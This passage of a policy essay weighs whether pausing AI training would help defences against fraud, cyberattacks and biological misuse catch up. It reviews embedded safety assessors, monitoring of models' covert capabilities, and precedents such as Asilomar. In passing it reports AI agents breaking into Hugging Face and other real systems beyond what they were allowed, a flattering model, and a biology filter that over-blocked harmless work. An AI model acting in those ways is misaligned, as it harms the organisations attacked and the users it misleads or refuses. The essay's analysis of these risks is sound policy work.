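OpenAI followed on 16 November with four narrower agreements, which it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of them, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the terms of the other two. The fourth assessor, Goodfire, will mainly advise OpenAI's own researchers.

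| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | Anthropic can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected released and unreleased models | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Models and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential material |
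| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them internal | No results on internal-only models |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access, but Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's, and safety researchers told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the programme falls far short of the promise. The most worrying term is the ban on publishing results about internal-only models, since nearly all the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on such a model. An independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will see Transluce's full findings, but Hugging Face and any organisation attacked in future will not.

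Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. That is reasonable for a weakness attackers could use, provided the delay has a fixed end.

Giving outside assessors employee-like access doesn't guarantee that the public sees the evidence. In November, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative (METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)). Anthropic said the material could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that the redactions mattered, so readers know evidence is missing but have to trust METR's reading of it.

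### How much safety comes from the safeguards?

Anthropic concluded in its August *Risk Report* that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. METR's best guess was that this was right as of July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such damage (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). METR put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or on training the models to behave well.

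Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. They thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose, based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. Their review was brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

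Anthropic's own argument also depends on its models having limited abilities. Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as acting harmfully without detection. The *Risk Report* lists among its limitations the possibility that these capabilities are stronger than Anthropic believes, or might change suddenly as models grow.

Stopping larger training runs would reduce the chance of a sudden change of that kind. But existing models also improve with better tools, so a judgement made in July may not hold for the same model a year later. Developers should repeat these assessments whenever they give an agent substantially better tools or wider access, even if they haven't retrained the model. The company with the invoice agent has no METR team to assess it, and an agent with limited skill at deception can still overpay an invoice, so the company will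 have to rely on the approval step and the spending limit.

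## Would a pause make these harms easier or harder to manage?

Many of the defences against these harms take a long time to put in place. The US government published its new DNA-screening policy in November 2026, but the rules don't take full effect until October 2027. Software maintainers have patched only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic has reported to them. A pause might help by giving people time to catch up, but that depends on which AI capability they are preparing for and when they start.

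### A simple model of exposure

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time it takes a capability to spread from the best AI models to ones anyone can get. When a leading company shows that a model can do something dangerous, defenders learn what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare before the capability spreads. Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that governments should put most of their effort into using this time.

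Simple arithmetic shows where a pause would and wouldn't help. Suppose a capability becomes widely available L months after it first appears, and the defences against it take T months. If defenders start when it first appears, people are exposed for T − L months, or not at all if T is smaller than L. The table counts months from today and uses L = 8 and T = 20, which are illustrative numbers, not estimates.

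| Capability and response | Widely available | Defences ready | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appears today, with or without a pause | Month 8 | Month 20 | 12 months |
| Due in 4 months, no pause, defenders start today | Month 12 | Month 20 | 8 months |
| Due in 4 months, 12-month pause, defenders start today | Month 24 | Month 20 | None |
| Due in 4 months, no pause, defenders wait until it appears | Month 12 | Month 24 | 12 months |
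| Due in 4 months, 12-month pause, defenders wait until it appears | Month 24 | Month 36 | 12 months |

A pause on training can delay only capabilities that don't exist yet, and the delay helps only if defenders start work before those capabilities appear. If they wait, the pause postpones the period of exposure without shortening it.

A pause could also change L. The best open-weight models have recently been about three or four months behind hosted ones in general ability and six to seven months in cybersecurity. A rule that stopped only systems stronger than the current best would let open-weight developers keep catching up at that speed. MIRI's draft treaty would slow them down because it bans even new models the size of DeepSeek-V3. If the treaty raised L from 8 months to 14, exposure to a capability that appears today would fall from 12 months to 6. A strict pause could therefore give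 some protection even against existing capabilities, as long as only hosted models have them.

A pause could also change T, for example if defenders had to work with weaker tools. If a 12-month pause made the defences take six months longer, exposure to the capability that appears today would rise from 12 months to 18. Exposure to the capability due in four months would still fall, from 8 months to 2, because the pause would delay that capability by 12 months and the defences by only six.

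In practice, some attackers get a capability early by stealing access keys, and most defences protect people gradually. Tools for voice cloning and making fake sexual images have been widely available for years, so there is no buffer left for a pause to extend.

### The delay can be shorter than the pause

The table assumes that a 12-month pause delays the next capability by 12 months, but the delay may be much shorter if research continues during the pause. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled Anthropic's decision to postpone its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he estimates that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low.

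Lifland expects more from a waiting period before companies may use a new model for AI research. If, starting in January 2027, companies had to wait 60 to 90 days before using each improved model this way, AI that could fully automate AI research would arrive about two months later. These estimates come from a forecasting model with very wide uncertainty ranges. Lifland would prefer to pause AI research itself as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown.

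Anthropic's delay may still be useful for other reasons. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from advancing the frontier to safety projects. Better protection of its model weights would also make theft less likely, and theft could spread a capability sooner than expected.

### What would the extra time be for?

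Amodei now believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability would let researchers greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, because today's models are capable enough to be worth studying. He writes that the question for anyone proposing a pause was always "what would you do with the extra time?" He thinks there was no good answer in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to show researchers how dangerous ones would behave. He compares studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

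That answer is mostly about making models behave as intended. It applies well to agents that break into other organisations' systems, but less well to fraud or biological weapons, where much of the useful work never depended on studying a capable model. Banks could have introduced payment delays in 2023, and DNA suppliers could have agreed on stricter checks. Extra time would have helped with these harms then too, if people had used it.

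The answer from OpenAI's Sam Altman is closer to Toner's. He said companies may have to slow down to give society time "to harden around some of these new capability levels", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He also said the break-in at Hugging Face had already led OpenAI to pause its own model training. A statement signed by 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies lists similar uses for the time, including addressing emerging risks, developing security measures and strengthening oversight. Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories want governments to develop the means of slowing down but are not yet asking for a slowdown.

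A pause would also slow the changes that defenders have to keep up with. A bank could test its fraud checks against the best voice-cloning tools without expecting better ones next month, and lawmakers would be more likely to finish a rule before the technology changed.

But extra time helps little without enough people to patch the flaws. Between May and early November 2026, maintainers patched about 100 a month of the flaws that Anthropic had reported. At that rate they would need more than three years to patch the roughly 4,500 that remained, even if no new reports arrived. Some of those reports are mistaken, which would shorten the job, but existing models would keep finding flaws. A year's pause would do far more for software security if AI companies used it to pay for extra reviewers and maintainers, though paying for them would also help without a pause.

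### Would defenders lose their lead?

In August 2026 Senator Sanders wrote to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to ask for a pause. In *Senator Sanders' Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues* (2026), Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that this would mainly help attackers. He argues that defenders need the best models to stay ahead, while a well-staffed group of attackers can make up for a weaker model with more labour, so a pause would let attackers catch up.

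A pause would shrink defenders' lead over attackers. Vetted organisations can use Mythos 5.2 with relaxed safeguards, while most attackers have to use a weaker model or get past the safeguards on a strong one. If open-weight models kept improving during a pause, attackers would eventually have similar tools. But attackers, like defenders, wouldn't get the next model, and software security now depends more on fixing flaws than on finding them. A model that was only better at finding flaws would mostly add to the backlog of unfixed ones. One that wrote reliable patches would be much more useful, and delaying it would be a real drawback of a pause, unless developers could get the same result by giving existing models better tools.

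Londoño also argues that some of the incidents Sanders cited are not reasons to pause. Models made by Anthropic and Meta attacked real systems because testers had given them internet access by mistake, so the remedy is better test environments, which companies could build whether or not training stopped. He accepts that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a stronger example of losing control, but thinks it taught defenders about a weakness they hadn't considered. That is true, although Hugging Face had not consented to being tested.

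### Getting more out of existing models

Engineers who couldn't train larger models would probably spend more time improving the ones they had, through agent software, fine-tuning and longer thinking. The campaign group PauseAI accepts that such improvements can make smaller models dangerous. Its *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* therefore proposes pausing large general models that meet any of three conditions: more than 10^12 parameters, more than 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or abilities expected to exceed GPT-4's. It also supports a pause on relevant improvements to algorithms and to how models run.

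The GPT-4 condition would now be very strict, because models that anyone can download passed that level long ago. It would stop many developers from training replacements for those models, which should slow the spread of newer abilities. PauseAI admits that a model's abilities are hard to predict before training and that software is harder to trace than hardware. Somebody who writes a better agent program for a model they already have needs no new chips and leaves little evidence. A ban on writing such programs would also affect thousands of ordinary software companies.

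Better chips cause a related problem. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher whom PauseAI quotes, notes that the computing power a given sum could buy doubled every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. After ten more years at that rate, the same money would buy 16 times as much. If a pause then ended suddenly, companies could use all that power at once to train much stronger models. Cheaper chips would affect misuse sooner, because they would lower the cost of running existing models during the pause. PauseAI proposes pausing relevant chip improvements as well, and not resuming training until developers know how to build AI safely.

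### Smaller and smaller actors

Toner separates two goals that people often confuse. The first is for governments to control the frontier, which involves a few companies with enormous computing clusters. The second is to keep dangerous people from ever getting a fixed capability, such as help for a beginner attacking a power grid. The second goal keeps getting harder, because a capability that first needed a world-class cluster may run on a gaming computer a couple of years later. She compares this to a world where bombs needed less and less uranium. Soil contains traces of uranium, so inspectors would eventually have to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land.

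In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (2026), Tobias Sytsma of RAND makes a similar point with an economic model in which people weigh the value of a capability against the cost of getting it. As the cost falls, more people have a reason to acquire it, and the gap widens between the number who want it and the number the authorities will accept.

PauseAI replies that governments could detect large projects by tracking chip sales. It thinks non-state groups could not secretly gather the resources to train human-level AI until at least a decade after the big companies could. That may be true, but it doesn't address misuse. Training a downloaded model to help with fraud can take a few chips and a few days, and tracking chip sales would not reveal it.

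Toner does support short delays, such as keeping new models private for months or years before anyone publishes an equivalent. She also wants better forecasts of dangerous capabilities, so that defenders can start preparing before a capability appears. She warns that her approach could still fail if several new threats arrived together, or if someone found a technique that suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking. A pause would make simultaneous threats less likely but could do little about such a technique.

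### If only some developers paused

International competition makes all of this harder, and it is one of Amodei's reasons for opposing a full pause. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his estimate that US frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. American companies also disagree with each other. Altman supports slower development, but Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has resisted a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

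For misuse, the main danger of a partial pause is that defenders would lose their early warning. In the earlier example of a capability due in four months, suppose the leading companies pause while a developer eight months behind them continues and publishes its weights. The capability would still become widely available in about month 12, unless that developer had depended on copying the leaders. But it would also first appear then, rather than in month 4. Defenders who had waited to see it would finish in month 32, so people would be exposed for 20 months instead of 12.

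PauseAI's solution is an international treaty enforced by sanctions and, in extreme cases, military action. It would avoid the problem if the countries that produce the best open-weight models joined. The more limited measures that some companies have adopted, such as Anthropic's six-week delay, are too short to reduce defenders' warning time by much.

### Would people use the time?

In an opinion article, Chris Koopman and Kevin Frazier (2026) of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that promotes new technology, doubt that a pause would produce better institutions. They argue that people understand a technology only by building and using it, so nobody can design institutions for one they have paused. They add that AI became safer through use after companies ignored the 2023 call for a pause.

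Companies have learned some lessons about managing harm by releasing models. After a flattering model reached the public, OpenAI promised to test for flattery, and Anthropic loosened its biology filter after seeing how much harmless work it blocked. A training pause would leave existing systems in use, so companies and regulators would keep learning from them. They might even learn more about these systems, because each model would stay in service longer, but they would learn less about how the next generation fails.

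Political attention might fade during a pause, however. Legislators tend to act when a new model or a scandal is in the news, and a quiet year could make AI seem less urgent. Legislators miss deadlines even without a pause. The European Union, for example, postponed its rules for high-risk systems by more than a year just before they were due to begin. If a pause ended on a fixed date, companies and governments that disliked the work of managing these harms could wait for the pause to end.

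PauseAI wants a pause with no set length, lasting until there is broad agreement that developers can build frontier AI safely. An open-ended pause gives developers no reason to simply wait it out, but governments could meet this condition for ending it without reducing fraud or protecting chatbot users from existing systems. A pause meant to help with these harms would need its own list of tasks, such as screening all DNA synthesis orders or setting up a working system for reporting AI incidents, and each task would need a budget and someone responsible for it.

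### Are present harms a reason to pause at all?

Most people who want to slow AI down are mainly worried about systems that don't exist yet. Amodei accepts that the July attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with the same tendencies could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Sanders relies more on recent events, but he too presents them as warnings.

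Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's safety efforts are badly inadequate for superintelligence, but he is much less worried about current models. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he writes that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems in practice, which leaves the economic and social effects. This is a fair description of hosted models in ordinary use, but it is too generous overall, because downloaded models can run without any safeguards and the UK's AI Security Institute has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested.

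Even so, present harms are a weak reason to stop training new models, because the systems that cause them would stay in use. These harms are a much better reason to repair or restrict those systems. They can still support a pause indirectly, as evidence that banks, courts and software maintainers adapt more slowly than AI improves.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974–75

Scientists have paused dangerous research before. In July 1974, a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to put off certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. One kind would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, and another, genes from viruses that cause cancer in animals. The group feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread.

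The pause lasted about seven months, and scientists seem to have respected it. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) set up an advisory committee, and in February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions that depended on the estimated risk of each experiment. These included laboratory barriers and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab. NIH issued detailed guidelines in June 1976.

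This is the best precedent for a pause that achieves something. The biologists had a narrow question, a meeting to settle it and enough expertise to design the precautions themselves. But few laboratories could do the experiments, and nobody was yet selling products made with the technique, so no customers lost anything when the work stopped. AI models are already in millions of homes, whereas the altered bacteria were not. NIH also relaxed its guidelines from the late 1970s as experience suggested the risk was lower than feared, which supports Koopman and Frazier's point about learning from use.

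### Gain-of-function research, 2014–17

In October 2014 the US government stopped funding new research that was likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or better at spreading between mammals. It asked scientists who already had grants for such work to stop voluntarily. The pause initially affected 21 projects, and NIH later let 10 of them continue.

Officials used the time mainly for study and consultation. NIH paid for a long analysis of the risks and benefits, the National Academies held two public meetings, and a biosecurity advisory board made recommendations in May 2016. The government lifted the pause in December 2017, when it introduced a new process for reviewing such projects. So it took more than three years to produce one narrow rule for a small field, and only a few projects went through the review over the next several years. In 2023 government auditors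 criticised the review's criteria as too vague, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to funding for such dangerous research.

If three years is typical, a 12-month pause on AI would end long before new rules were ready. AI legislation might move faster, since much of it already exists in draft, but it also affects far more people and companies. The funding pause did nothing about results that scientists had already published, including two 2012 papers on making bird flu spread between ferrets, just as a ban on training would not recall published weights. The funding pause was easier to enforce than a training ban would be, because the government only had to withhold its own money, but privately funded and foreign laboratories could carry on.

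### Italy's block on ChatGPT, 2023

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023 over privacy concerns. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April after meeting the authority's conditions, Fortune (2023) reported. It had added clearer privacy information, a way for people to object to the use of their data in training, and an age check. The changes were limited, but OpenAI made them within four weeks because it could not serve Italian customers until it did.

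In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) compared the public activity of more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain shortly before and after Italy blocked ChatGPT. In the first two working days of the block, less experienced programmers in Italy became about 10% more likely to produce any work on a given day. Experienced programmers' output didn't change systematically, but over four working days they became about a fifth less likely to mark a reported problem as solved. ChatGPT may have been distracting beginners or giving them faulty code, while helping experts find bugs.

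*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), the first version of the study, reported a 50% fall in output. That figure covered only two days of finished software releases by users who listed an employer or other organisation, and the other measures showed no significant change. The 2024 results replace it and are better evidence, but they still cover only a few days and use the age of a person's GitHub account as a rough measure of experience.

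Users also looked for ways around the block. In the days after it began, searches rose sharply for VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another country. Use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, jumped too. Kreitmeir and Raschky had no daily figures for actual VPN use, so the number of people who got through is unknown. Many employers prohibit such tools on their networks, so people probably used them mostly on private devices.

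Italy withdrew a product that people were already using, whereas a training pause would leave such products in place. Italy's experience is therefore a better guide to restricting a hosted model in one country than to a training pause. A worldwide withdrawal, like that of Fable 5 in June 2026, is harder to get around with a VPN, but users can still switch to another company's model or one they have downloaded.
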